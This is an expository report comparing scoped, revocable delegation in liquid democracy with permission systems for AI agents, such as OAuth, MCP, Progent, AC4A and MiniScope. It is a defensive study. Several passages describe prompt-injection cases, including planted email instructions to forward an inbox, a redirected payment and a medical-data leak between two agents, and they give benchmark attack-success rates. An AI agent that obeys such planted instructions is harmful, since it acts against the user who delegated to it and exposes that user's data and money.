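# Revocable and scoped delegation of authority to AI agents, with evidence from liquid democracy

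## Background on liquid democracy and AI agent permissions

Delegation means giving someone else the authority to act on one's behalf. Most familiar forms are broad and last for a fixed period. Voters, for example, choose a member of parliament to represent them on every subject for several years. Liquid democracy is a voting system that lets people delegate their votes on a single subject and take them back at any time. AI agents are programs in which a language model takes actions such as sending mail or paying bills. Users give them authority in a similar form, as permissions that cover a task and that the user can withdraw.

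The same few terms apply to both fields. A *delegator* gives authority to a *delegate*, who acts on it. The *scope* of a delegation is the range of subjects, actions, resources, amounts and times it covers. *Revocation* means deliberately ending the delegation. If a delegate can pass the authority on, the delegations form a *delegation chain*, and the human at its start is the *principal*.

### Liquid democracy

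In a direct democracy every member votes on every question, and in a representative one a few elected members vote for everybody until the next election. Liquid democracy lets each member choose, issue by issue, whether to vote directly or delegate the vote. *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns* (Grossi and Nitsche, 2026) lists its six components: direct participation, representation through delegation, topic-specific delegation, transitivity, change of delegations and instant recall. Nitsche belongs to the Berlin association behind LiquidFeedback, the best documented software of this kind, so the list describes a working program as well as an ideal.

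Suppose an organisation has four members, Dan, Ana, Ben and Cleo. Each of them can vote directly on any issue or name a delegate to vote in their place. They can also limit a delegation to one topic, so Ana can let Ben vote for her on transport but keep her own vote on schools. Delegations are transitive, so if Ben doesn't vote, he passes Ana's vote along with his own to the delegate he has chosen. Ana can replace Ben or recall the delegation at any time.

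In LiquidFeedback, a member can receive delegations from any number of others but can delegate to at most one person. Whoever votes casts their own vote plus every vote that has reached them through delegation. Suppose Dan delegates to Ana on transport issues, Ana to Ben, and Ben to Cleo. If only Cleo votes, she casts all four votes. If Ben also votes, he casts three of the four (his own, Ana's and Dan's) and Cleo casts only her own.

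Ben can vote without recalling his delegation to Cleo. The software automatically pauses the delegation (a *suspension*) for that one activity on that one issue, and it stays in force for everything else. Recall, the liquid-democracy term for revocation, suits a member who has lost confidence in the delegate. As Grossi and Nitsche describe it, a delegation specifies who should act for a member if the member does not act, and it can cover issues that nobody has raised yet. In LiquidFeedback, a delegation adds weight to the delegate's vote and also to the delegate's support for proposals during the discussion before the vote.

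The idea of liquid democracy predates the term. In 1884 Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) published a plan for parliamentary elections with transferable votes in districts that elect several members. In 2002 the computer scientist Bryan Ford proposed something close to the modern scheme under the name "delegative democracy". Ford (2020) recounts in *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* that the phrase "liquid democracy" seems to have first appeared on a now-defunct wiki, from a user called "sayke". He adds that the term has no standard definition, which is a reason to keep using the six components. LiquidFeedback then put the idea into practice, most visibly in the German Pirate Party, and Google and several blockchain organisations have tried their own versions.

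### How an AI agent gets authority

Ana also uses AI agents. She has authorised a travel agent, T, to make bookings up to 2,000 euros, and has also authorised a mail agent, M. T passes payments to a payment agent, P. Both T and M use a calendar agent, C, and C uses a room-booking agent, D. Authority therefore reaches D along two chains, one through T and one through M.

A language model by itself only produces text. A developer makes an agent by wrapping the model in a program that gives it tools, which are functions for tasks such as searching flights or reading a calendar. The model's output names a tool and supplies the inputs. The program sends the request to the relevant service and returns the answer to the model, which then chooses the next step. The airline or bank that receives the request can check the *token* sent with it, a digital credential that proves what the program may do,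 but cannot see what Ana asked for.

The common web standard for issuing such tokens is OAuth. It replaced the practice of giving a program one's password, and Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026), in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, explain what was wrong with that. The program had to store the password. It could reach far more of the account than it needed, for as long as it liked. And the owner could shut out one program only by changing the password, which shut out all the others as well. Under OAuth a token takes the place of the password, in these steps:

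1. T asks for access to Ana's account with a booking service.
2. Ana logs in at an authorisation server, which the booking service trusts, and approves the request. T never sees her password.
3. The authorisation server issues T an access token with a scope, for example permission to read bookings but not to change them.
4. T presents the token with each request, and the booking service validates it before it answers.

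Access tokens are short-lived, which limits the damage if one leaks. When a token expires, T can use a second credential, the refresh token, to get a new one, unless the authorisation server has cancelled the refresh token, for instance because Ana has revoked T's access. The authorisation server applies its policies when it creates an access token, and afterwards the booking service only needs to check the token itself. The basic kind, a bearer token, works for anyone who holds it, while stricter kinds require the sender to prove possession of a secret key. OAuth 2.0 dates from October 2012. Version 2.1, which adds later security fixes, was still a draft in September 2026, and the working group planned to submit it for approval in December.

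OAuth governs access to a service, but agents also need a uniform way to find and call tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), introduced by Anthropic, provides one. Developers now download its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). A service publishes its tools through an MCP server, and the agent's program connects as a client. MCP's authorisation rules build on OAuth 2.1 but are optional. A server that adopts them must accept only tokens issued for that server, and a client should request only the scopes its task needs. If a call requires another scope, the server identifies it and the client requests a token that includes it. MCP tools are "model-controlled", meaning that the model determines when to use them. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a call.

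The current version, of 28 July 2026, tightened these rules. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, finds that all six changes follow established OAuth practice. The protocol still lacks a standard way to handle chains like Ana's. Its lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *The New MCP Roadmap*, describe authorisation as "built around a person approving access in a browser". Support for agents that work while the user is absent, or that hand narrower authority to sub-agents, is a priority for coming releases. Carleton (2026), in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, announced in June that an organisation can now grant its staff access to MCP servers centrally, through the system they log in with. This spares employees repeated consent prompts, but it also means that an agent may hold authority its user never personally gave.

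Another tradition in computer security relies on *capabilities*, credentials that themselves prove a request is authorised, so the service does not have to look up who is asking and what that person may do. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early Decentralized Identity Foundation draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, argues for capabilities using the example of a nightclub that admits anyone who knows a personal code. A member who tells a friend the code cannot shut the friend out later without changing it for both of them, and the club cannot tell which of the two came in. The report classes this as impersonation, whereas delegation requires that the friend's access be separately revocable and its use traceable to the friend.

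They think capabilities suit AI agents because an agent may exist for only a few seconds, too briefly for a lasting identity to mean much. They also concede that capabilities depend on secrets, and that nobody yet knows whether a cleverly worded prompt could get an agent to reveal one.

Capabilities follow a rule called *attenuation*, under which authority may shrink but never grow as it is passed on. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a recent design based on this rule, turns the user's authorisation into a first grant that fixes the purpose, the kinds of data, the permitted operations, where data may go and how many times an agent may delegate further. An agent that passes on a capability can narrow any of these limits but cannot widen them. A program outside the language model then allows or blocks every action that would move data, so the limits hold even if the model proposes an action that would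 break them.

### Two proposals for delegating to agents

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, define authenticated delegation as instructing an AI system so that third parties, such as a service receiving its request, can verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human user, and that it has the permissions its actions need. The user issues and cryptographically signs a delegation credential, which identifies the agent and its properties, states the permissions and the contexts in which they apply, and carries information about the user. The design extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, an addition to OAuth that confirms who a user is, so existing services could adopt it without starting from scratch. The paper also outlines a method for turning permissions written in ordinary language into precise access rules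 that an auditor can inspect.

Their example of a holiday booking is close to Ana's case. She could paste her card number into the prompt and tell T to stay under 2,000 euros, but then the limit holds only as long as the model follows the instruction, and text planted on a web page might make it ignore the instruction. South and colleagues would have the booking service store the card and enforce the limit.

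They also give a reason to tell the service about an agent's limitations as well as its permissions. In a hypothetical case, a doctor's agent that can read only text logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats it as a doctor with full abilities, the agent skips a specialist's video assessment, and the doctor relies on an incomplete diagnosis. A credential that stated the limitation would have let the portal request human review.

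In 2025 they judged MCP too narrow for this purpose because it offered communication and optional access controls but no broader identity management. The maintainers' plans of August 2026 address much of that gap. By November 2026 the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) treated such proposals as an established line of work. Within them, it distinguished establishing who acts on whose behalf from limiting the authority each agent receives.

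*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, considers delegation from the delegator's perspective. It draws on the study of human organisations and treats delegation as a series of decisions about who does a task. Each decision also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, and needs clear boundaries and intent and some basis for trust. The delegator may be a human or another agent, so the framework covers both Ana's decision to use T and T's decision to use P. It sets five requirements. Delegators should continuously assess a delegate's current state, and should be able to replace it mid-task. Records should show who caused a success or a failure. Markets should match tasks to agents at large scale, and the system should survive the failure of some of its parts.

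Tomašev and colleagues argue that how tight a permission should be depends largely on what is at stake and whether the effects can be undone. Sending an email, unlike drafting one, is irreversible. An agent can hold standing permissions for routine, reversible work. For high-stakes work, it should get access only when it needs it and only for the duration of the task, with human approval where appropriate. When it delegates a sub-task, it must pass on only the permissions that sub-task requires, which is another case of attenuation. If an agent's reputation score drops suddenly or a monitor flags suspicious behaviour, Tomašev and colleagues want its tokens to be revoked automatically and at once along the whole chain.

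The two proposals fit together reasonably well, since a credential like the one South and colleagues describe could carry the permissions that Tomašev and colleagues want delegators to set. The credential is closer to practical use because it builds on standards that web services already run. The broader framework requires reputation records and monitoring at every link of a delegation chain, which is far more than OAuth provides.

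### Where the two fields meet

No published work appears to apply liquid democracy to the permissions of AI agents, although a vote that its owner can recall resembles a permission that its owner can revoke. The nearest is *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of AI agents and blockchains, which calls liquid democracy "a natural model for AI delegation". Its proposal concerns votes, which people would delegate to an AI agent on topics where the agent knows more than they do. The survey warns that one capable agent could then collect delegations from many users. Ford had already considered delegating voting power to algorithms. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) uses liquid democracy inside a single AI system, where groups of answers sampled from a language model act as voters and delegate to one another until one answer prevails.

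*Delegation Rights* (2026) starts from questions of property and agency and makes some of the same demands for AI agent permissions. It argues that an account holder's authorisation of an AI agent should be explicit, granular, specific to a task and revocable, and that the holder should be able to end the agent's authority without closing the account. This closely resembles topic-specific delegation with instant recall. No source infers from this resemblance that the experience of liquid democracy applies to AI agents, and three differences could invalidate that inference.

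Permissions can be copied, so T, M and C can all hold permission to read Ana's calendar at the same time, whereas her vote reaches Cleo once and is added to a single total. A vote has no effect until the count, but an agent acts immediately, so T may have bought the ticket before Ana thinks of stopping it. A human proxy such as Ben, unlike T, is Ana's peer and has a vote of his own.

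## How a delegation is limited to a subject or a task

### Subject areas in voting

Ana trusts Ben on transport but not on everything. *The Principles of LiquidFeedback* (Behrens, Kistner and colleagues, 2014) explains that the program lets her delegate every issue in the organisation (or in one of its chapters), every issue in a subject area such as traffic, or a single issue. When delegations overlap, the most specific one applies. If Ana names Cleo for everything, Ben for transport and another member, Eva, for one vote on a new tram line, Eva acts for her on the tram line, Ben on other transport issues and Cleo on the rest.

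A member can make one broad delegation and refine it later. Grossi and Nitsche explain that, for each topic, the software combines every member's most specific delegation into one network, so nobody has two delegates on the same issue.

In Google Votes, an experiment on Google's internal social network, each delegation applied to one category, such as "food" or "events", and whoever created an issue gave it exactly one category (Hardt and Lopes, 2015). The software could handle several categories per issue, but the designers kept to one for simplicity. With two categories, a voter could have had two delegates for the same issue, and the system would have needed a rule for choosing between them.

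Both systems give a good deal of power to the person who files a proposal. Behrens and colleagues draw the same eight members with the same delegations twice, for an issue about finances and for one about traffic. On finances, Chris can cast three votes and Fran two. On traffic, Chris can cast one and Fran five. A congestion charge could go under either heading. Suppose that only Chris and Fran vote on it, on opposite sides. Chris wins by three to two if the proposer files it under finances, and Fran wins by five to one if it goes under traffic, although nobody has changed a delegation or an opinion.

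Behrens and colleagues think that people, not an algorithm, must decide which area a proposal belongs to. LiquidFeedback has no moderator with special powers, so the participants choose the area. The organisation's rules must define the areas and the resolutions each may pass. A resolution passed in the wrong area is void, as when a committee exceeds its authority. The software doesn't enforce this, so someone has to notice the error and persuade the organisation to act on it. Hardt and Lopes describe no procedure for challenging a category.

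### Who classifies an agent's action

A permission for an AI agent raises a similar question, though no source makes the comparison. Ana might allow T to read her calendar but not change it. Someone must then decide beforehand whether a request T sends to the calendar counts as reading or changing it.

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a framework that checks an agent's requests before they reach an application. Each permission pairs a resource with an action, such as reading the calendar for March 2027. The calendar's developer decides which permissions each request needs by supplying a function that takes the request and returns them. AC4A lets the request through only if the permissions Ana has granted together cover everything it needs. AC4A has no independent way to check the developer's function.

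That function is easy to get wrong. Sharma and Grossman give a sample for a calendar, in which a request counts as writing if its name contains a word such as "create" or "edit", and as reading otherwise. A request called "delete_event" would need only read permission, although they class deletion as writing elsewhere in the paper. The function may also be too coarse. If it works in whole months, a request for 9 to 13 March needs permission for all of March, so AC4A refuses it when Ana has granted only those five days.

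Under OAuth, the service that defines the scopes decides which calls each one allows, and its scope names can mislead. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) used Google's documentation to work out which calls each Google Calendar scope allows. The scope "events.readonly" sounds broader than "events.owned.readonly", but it allows fewer calls. They also found that 24 of the calendar's 37 calls could run under scopes from more than one branch of the hierarchy, so even someone who knows exactly which call T will make still has to choose a scope for it.

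In both designs the classification comes from outside the agent. If a language model classified its own actions, text planted on a web page could cause it to mislabel them.

### From broad scopes to exact limits

Token scopes are the coarsest kind of limit in common use. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that the problem is that a scope covers a type of operation, such as initiating a transfer, but not the particular transfer, with its amount and recipient, that the user's task implies. The paper proposes PAuth, which authorises only the particular operations implied by the task.

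Scopes can be narrower than they usually are. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) gives the example of "read:calendar:availability". This scope is enough for an agent that only needs to know when someone is free, but it doesn't limit the agent to a particular week.

Rules on individual tool calls can limit a delegation to a specific task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its inputs. A rule could allow T to book a hotel only when the city is Lisbon and the price is at most 900 euros. Conditions can compare numbers, check a value against a list or match a text pattern. A program outside the language model tests every call against the rules, so the result doesn't depend on what the model has read.

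Few people would write such rules for every task, so several systems have a language model write them. *Contextual Agent Security* (2025) introduced Conseca, which generates a policy from the user's request, the tools' documentation and context that the developer has marked as trusted. An ordinary program then enforces the policy. When the program denies an action, it returns a reason, and the agent can propose another action or ask the user.

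A policy written at the start may turn out too narrow, because an agent often learns what a task requires only while doing it. Progent therefore lets the policy change. Shi and colleagues use the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that a colleague has emailed:

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model that writes the policy proposes to allow reading mail, looking up the account and posting. Since this adds permissions, it needs approval.
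3. The agent finds the account name, and the next policy allows posts to that account only. Since this removes permissions, it takes effect at once.
4. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the policy-writing model falls for it and proposes to allow outgoing mail, that again counts as an addition, which the approver can refuse.

Adding and removing permissions can be distinguished exactly. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), and otherwise an expansion. A solver, a program that decides logical formulas, checks this condition over all possible inputs. In March 2026, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warned that planted text in a tool's output could lead Progent's update step to relax its own restrictions. The solver prevents this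 from happening silently, but only the approver can block the change.

Limits on time and money differ from other limits because they depend on what has happened so far. MiniScope, for example, can grant a permission for one session and discard it when the session ends. *CreepScope* (2026) explains why checking each call can't replace such a limit. An agent may need the calendar for ten minutes but keep access for a month. Every call it makes is authorised, yet for almost the whole month it holds a permission it doesn't need.

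### Ana's travel grant written out

AC4A's pairs and Progent's conditions together suggest a general form. A grant is a set of rules, each made up of an action, a set of resources and a condition. A request passes if at least one rule names its action, includes its resource and has a condition that is true at that moment. Suppose Ana wants T to arrange a trip to a conference in Lisbon, within her limit of 2,000 euros. Her grant could look like this, with every rule expiring on 31 January:

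| Action | Resources | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Flights and hotels | Travel between 9 and 13 March |
| Read free times | Ana's calendar | 9 to 13 March only |
| Book | One return flight to Lisbon | Price plus earlier bookings at most 2,000 euros |
| Book | One hotel stay in Lisbon | At most four nights; price plus earlier bookings at most 2,000 euros |
| Pay, through P | Ana's stored card | Payee and amount match an unpaid booking made under this grant |
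| Create an event | Ana's calendar, 9 to 13 March | The event records a booking made under this grant |

T first books a flight for 1,150 euros, which the third rule allows. It then tries to book a hotel for 940 euros, but the request fails because it would bring the total to 2,090 euros, above the limit of 2,000. A hotel for 780 euros passes and brings the total to 1,930. If someone tricks T into asking P to send 780 euros to another company, the payment fails because the payee doesn't match. T can't move a meeting on 10 March to make room for the flight, because no rule covers changing an existing event. If T waits until 2 February to book a hotel, the request fails because the deadline has passed.

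A token with the scope "create bookings" would express almost none of this. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* illustrates the general danger with an assistant that is allowed to send one summary to one person. The written policy is correct, but the system turns it into a token that permits sending mail, so the mail service correctly validates the token even when the assistant writes to somebody else. According to the survey, everything the credentials and checks allow in practice must fall within what the policy permits. For Ana, either the token must carry the spending limit, the dates and the payee, or a program must check them before a request reaches the airline.

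A grant can also be too small. If Ana left out the calendar, T might book a flight during a meeting. *Visual Authority Drift* (2026), which studies how the layout of permission screens affects agents' choices, sorts those choices into minimum, broad and deny. It counts both granting too much access and refusing access the task needs as errors, and a correct choice in one group of permissions can't make up for a wrong one in another.

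*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) questions whether every task has a single smallest sufficient grant. For example, T could avoid a clash by reading the free times in all of Ana's calendars, or by reading the full entries in her work calendar alone. Neither set of permissions contains the other, and which is less intrusive depends on what Ana minds more. The permissions an agent needs also depend on its plan. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* recommends that an agent first look for a plan π that achieves the goal well enough and whose required permissions A(π) lie within the existing grant G (A(π) ⊆ G). The agent should ask for more permissions only if it finds no such plan.

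### Which rule wins

When two rules conflict over the same request, LiquidFeedback applies the most specific delegation. Permission systems more often combine two other principles. Under *deny by default*, a request fails unless a rule allows it, and under *deny overrides*, a rule that forbids a request takes precedence over any rule that allows it. AC4A uses the first, since users can only grant permissions and everything else is denied. Progent uses both, checking a tool's forbidding rules before its allowing rules and blocking any call that matches neither.

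Suppose Ana has a standing ban on non-refundable tickets and then allows a particular one to Lisbon as an exception. T could buy it if the most specific rule took precedence, but if denials override permissions, T can't buy it until she edits the ban.

No source compares the voting rule with the other two, but their effects may explain why each suits its own field. When Ana names Eva for the tram vote, Eva replaces Ben and Ana's vote still counts once, so the exception creates no extra power. But an exception to a ban gives T a power it didn't have. An attacker who could get one narrow permission into the policy would defeat the ban, however broad it was. Deny overrides prevents this, but it makes more work for Ana when the exception is genuine.

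Progent reverses LiquidFeedback's order by consulting the general policy first. A company, a developer or a user can set this policy, which stays fixed across tasks. The policy for the current task decides only the calls that the general policy neither allows nor forbids. The model that writes the task policy therefore can't lift a general ban or withdraw a general permission. In one of their main tests, Shi and colleagues put non-sensitive, read-only tools in the general policy, so the agent could use them even for tasks that didn't need them.

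Ana may also think she has withdrawn all authority over something when an overlapping entry still grants it. In AC4A, she might grant access to October and later to the whole year. If she then removes October, T can still read October, because the permission for the year covers it. Similarly, in LiquidFeedback, if Ana removes Ben as her delegate for transport, her general delegation to Cleo applies there again.

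### What the main systems achieve

The most direct evidence on attacks comes from tests of Progent. Shi and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while an attacker plants instructions in the data their tools return. With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% with no defence to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents still completed about as many legitimate tasks as they did without Progent.

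These figures come from a pessimistic set-up that approved every expansion automatically, as a careless user might. A policy written once from the user's request and never updated already reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%, which suggests that most of the protection comes from matching the permissions to the task at the start. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Attacks on agents built on newer models succeeded less often even without Progent. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rate was 6.8% without Progent and 0.5% with it. All these models are well behind those of late 2026, so the reductions are more informative than the starting rates.

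The tests also offer some evidence that finer limits work better. One rival defence used a language model to pick the tools a task needed and removed the others. It stopped fewer attacks than Progent and completed fewer tasks, because it could only allow or block a tool entirely, regardless of the inputs.

Two kinds of attack can still succeed. In ASB, most failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Progent also offers no protection against an attack that stays within the permissions. If a web page persuades T to choose the attacker's hotel from several in Lisbon that are all affordable and available on the right dates, no rule in Ana's grant will block the booking.

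MiniScope reduces the permissions an agent holds beyond what its task needs. The agent submits a plan, and MiniScope gives each OAuth scope a weight based on the number of calls it allows. It then selects the set of scopes with the lowest total weight that covers every call in the plan, and asks the user for any the agent doesn't yet hold. This added 1 to 6% to the running time.

Zhu and colleagues compared the results with those of language models told to choose the least permission, using artificial requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. Commercial models found the best answer in 70 to 83% of cases, and open models in 20 to 34%. GPT-5's choices allowed on average 3 to 12% more calls than necessary, depending on the type of task. In the worst case, the open model Qwen3 allowed 2.19 times as many calls as necessary on requests that involved several services. The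 models did worst with services such as Google Calendar, where broad scopes contain several layers of narrower ones.

The calculation is only as reliable as the plan. If a planted instruction adds "delete this email" to the plan, MiniScope requests the smallest permission for deleting email, and the user has to notice the problem. Its scopes also don't restrict the inputs, so once M may send mail, it may send it to anyone. Counting calls is a rough measure of danger, since a scope with one call that deletes files can do more harm than a scope with ten that read them.

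Sharma and Grossman demonstrate AC4A through case studies, including a flight booking that uses Outlook Calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. AC4A is distinctive in applying the same permissions to agents that use a web browser as well. Before such an agent sees a page, AC4A hides the parts the agent has no permission for. T could see the days of the conference in Ana's online calendar, but not the rest of the month.

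### Scope in products today

Commercial products mostly use coarser limits than these research systems. According to Zhu and colleagues (December 2025), OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs low-risk actions automatically and asks the user before high-risk ones, such as network access. OpenAI thus decides which actions are high-risk, and the user's current task has little effect on that decision.

Coding agents are hard to limit by tool because one of their tools can do almost anything. Pi, an open-source toolkit for building these agents, has four built-in tools: one reads files, two change them, and one runs any command the model writes. A rule that allows or forbids the fourth tool applies equally to listing files and deleting them. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) adds a system called CapScope, which recognises common commands that only read or search. CapScope also fixes the agent's maximum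 permissions for the whole task before the agent sees any text from the project, so instructions hidden in the project's files can't influence them.

Connectors, which link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail, request a fixed set of permissions once, when the user sets them up. Zhu and colleagues examined nine connectors and found that six requested more than their advertised functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, advertised only for reading mail, needed permission for 32 calls but obtained it for 50, including calls that change and delete mail. ChatGPT's calendar connector needed 5 but obtained 12. Claude's Gmail and calendar connectors obtained no more than they needed, but its Google Drive connector needed 27 and obtained 45.

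*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which gives agents access to the payment company Stripe, and the agent frameworks LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent can use. By default, none of them checks, when the model calls a tool, whether that call and its specific values are authorised. A developer who gives P the payment tool must therefore add a separate check to limit the amount or the payee. The paper offers one, ScopeGate, which blocks any call it can't confirm as authorised.

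### When permissions or proxies combine

When a person delegates different subjects to different people, the resulting votes can contradict each other. Christoff and Grossi (2017), in *Binary Voting with Delegable Proxy*, studied this problem for votes on logically connected questions. Suppose an organisation votes on whether to build a tram line and whether to raise parking charges, and everyone agrees that it can afford the tram only if the charges go up. Ana delegates her vote on the tram to Ben, who handles transport for her, and her vote on the charges to Cleo, who handles finances. Ben favours both measures and Cleo opposes both, so each has a consistent position. But Ana's votes support building the tram without raising the charges, which all three agree is unaffordable.

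In *Pairwise Liquid Democracy*, Brill and Talmon (2018) let voters delegate single comparisons between two options and found a related problem. Suppose Ana must rank a bus route, a tram and a cycle path, and delegates each pair to a different person. Ben prefers the bus to the tram, Cleo the tram to the cycle path, and Eva the cycle path to the bus. Ana's ballot is then circular and has no first choice, even though each of the three people could have a consistent ranking.

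One remedy for inconsistent ballots on connected questions lets a voter adopt a delegate's opinion only where the resulting set of opinions stays consistent. For rankings, Brill and Talmon adapted voting rules to accept contradictory ballots. Roughly, the rules look for the nearest set of ballots with a clear winner and elect that winner. LiquidFeedback avoids the circular ranking more simply by treating competing proposals as one issue, so a single delegate ranks them all for Ana. It does not prevent inconsistency across separate issues like the tram and the parking charges. How much harm this does is debatable, because majority voting can produce inconsistent results even when every ballot is consistent.

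With agents, a combination of permissions can itself cause harm. Suppose Ana lets M read her mail and create calendar events. She also widens T's grant so that it can read event details and write to hotels about her arrival. M then follows an instruction planted in an email and copies her latest medical results into the notes of the Lisbon event. T reads the event and includes the notes in its message to the hotel. Each agent acted within its permissions, and neither could both read her mail and write to strangers, but together they could do so through the calendar. The original grant, which showed T only her free times, would have prevented the leak.

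One remedy is to prohibit certain combinations of permissions. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposes choosing an agent's credentials for each task, within the limits of its role, and ruling out listed combinations. An agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however it reasons. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) looks for dangerous combinations across several agents before deployment and flags those that need an approval step or a redesign. Ana's case requires a check across agents because neither M nor T alone holds a suspicious combination.

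Ana can avoid contradictory votes by giving related issues to the same delegate, but giving related permissions to the same AI agent makes a leak easier, because that agent then has the permissions for every step. No source draws this contrast.

Another remedy attaches the limit to the data. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes several systems that do this. CaMeL records which values derive from which sources and checks them when the agent calls a tool. Fides labels data as confidential or untrusted and keeps the labels on as the agent works. Under such a system, the medical results would remain marked as private inside the calendar event, and the check on T's message would stop them. However, the labels have to stay attached through every transfer between programs, and somebody has to decide when private data may be released, since the hotel needs Ana's name. An agent can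 also infer information it isn't allowed to see. Sharma and Grossman mention an agent that may see only this week's calendar but can infer part of next week's from a meeting marked "weekly".

Combined permissions can exceed a limit on quantity as well as leak a secret. If Ana wants one ticket and two agents each have permission to buy one, they can buy two without either breaking its own limit. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* recommends a shared record in which an agent reserves part of the allowance before it buys. Checking what is left and reserving it must be a single step, or both agents could claim the last ticket. Few systems keep such records, though one called Bounded Agents tracks a session's history and budget. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and named limits on combined actions as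 one of the field's two main gaps. The other was enforcement at the moment an agent acts.

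## Chains of delegated votes and the concentration of power

The scope of a delegation limits the subjects on which Ben can vote for Ana, but not how many other people's votes he can hold. Critics of liquid democracy worry that a few *super-voters*, members who hold very many delegated votes, could decide most questions.

### How votes add up

A member's weight is the most votes they can cast, counting their own and every vote that delegations can bring them. In the chain from Dan through Ana and Ben to Cleo, Dan's weight is 1, Ana's 2, Ben's 3 and Cleo's 4. Cleo can therefore cast Dan's vote, though Dan may never have heard of Cleo.

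A voter with more weight doesn't always have more power. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of three voters with weights of five, four and one, where half of the ten votes is enough to pass a proposal. The voter with five can pass it alone. The other two can pass it without that voter only if they both vote for it, so the voter with four has no more power than the voter with one.

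Chains also leave some power with the people in the middle. *Power in Liquid Democracy* (Zhang and Grossi, 2020) measures this by adapting the Banzhaf index. A member's Banzhaf index is the share of all possible groups of the other members that would go from losing to winning if that member joined. In the adapted version, a delegated vote counts for a group only if everyone on the path to the final voter belongs to it. Suppose a proposal needs three of the four votes. If Dan, Ana and Ben all delegate directly to Cleo, her index is 1/2. If their votes reach her through the chain from Dan to Ana to Ben to Cleo, her index is 1/4, the same as Ana's and Ben's, because she depends on Ben for three of her four votes. Dan's index falls from 1/4 to 0 because the other three can already win without him.

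### The German Pirate Party

The fullest evidence on super-voters comes from the German Pirate Party, which ran the largest installation of LiquidFeedback and used it to find out what its members thought. Kling and colleagues analysed daily copies of the database from 13 August 2010 to 25 November 2013. The system had 13,836 registered users, who made 14,964 delegations and cast 499,009 votes on 6,517 proposals, grouped into 3,565 issues.

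Most voters held no delegations, while a few held a great many. The weights followed a power law with an exponent of 1.38, which is low enough that the few largest weights make up much of the total. Only 38 users ever held more than 100 delegations. *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) mentions one super-voter, a linguistics professor at the University of Bamberg, whose vote "was like a decree" according to the news magazine *Der Spiegel*.

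The inequality grew over time, and mutual delegations became rarer as ordinary members increasingly delegated to super-voters who didn't delegate back. After a party congress in 2011, members began to argue about whether such a system was democratic, and many stopped using it.

Kling and colleagues distinguished two kinds of power to study how the super-voters used their votes. A voter has *potential power* in a vote if their weight is large enough to decide it, given how everyone else voted. They have *exercised power* if the result would have been different without their ballot. Potential power grew roughly in proportion to weight, but exercised power grew much more slowly. On average, powerful users reversed the result in only about a third of the votes they could have decided. When the researchers removed all delegated votes, 84.9% of the results stayed the same.

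Super-voters also sided with the majority more often than ordinary members did, even when the majority was counted without delegations, and they approved more proposals. A fitted curve puts the chance of a yes vote at 69% for a member with a weight of 1 and 76% for one with a weight of 100. The difference mattered because a proposal typically needed two thirds of the votes. As members gained experience, their approval rate fell from about 80% in their first votes to below 50%, but it settled at about 70% when the votes that delegates cast for them are included. Kling and colleagues call this a stabilising effect, because otherwise hardly any proposal would eventually have passed, though members who opposed those proposals might see it as a bias towards approval.

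The super-voters had not approved proposals unusually often before they received their delegations. The researchers suggest that a large voting weight brings social pressure, because a single no vote can then sink a proposal. They also credit public voting, careful choice of delegates and the threat of immediate recall. They did not test any of these explanations. Shared opinions explain little, since delegators and their future delegates had voted the same way 61% of the time, compared with 51% for two random users.

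The study offers only limited reassurance about how super-voters behaved. Its graphs leave out voters with more than 100 delegations, who were too few for reliable statistics, so they show little about the most powerful voters. The 84.9% figure comes from deleting the delegated votes, and nobody knows how the delegators would have voted themselves. The analysis of power covers only final votes, but in LiquidFeedback delegations also add weight to a member's support for proposals before the vote. Kling and colleagues see no reason to assume that the super-voters' restraint will last.

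### When delegation makes a group less accurate

A super-voter who is wrong takes many votes along. To study this risk, theorists consider questions with a right and a wrong answer. Each voter has a *competence*, the probability of voting correctly, and the *gain* from delegation is

gain = P(the group is right with delegation) − P(the group is right if everyone votes directly).

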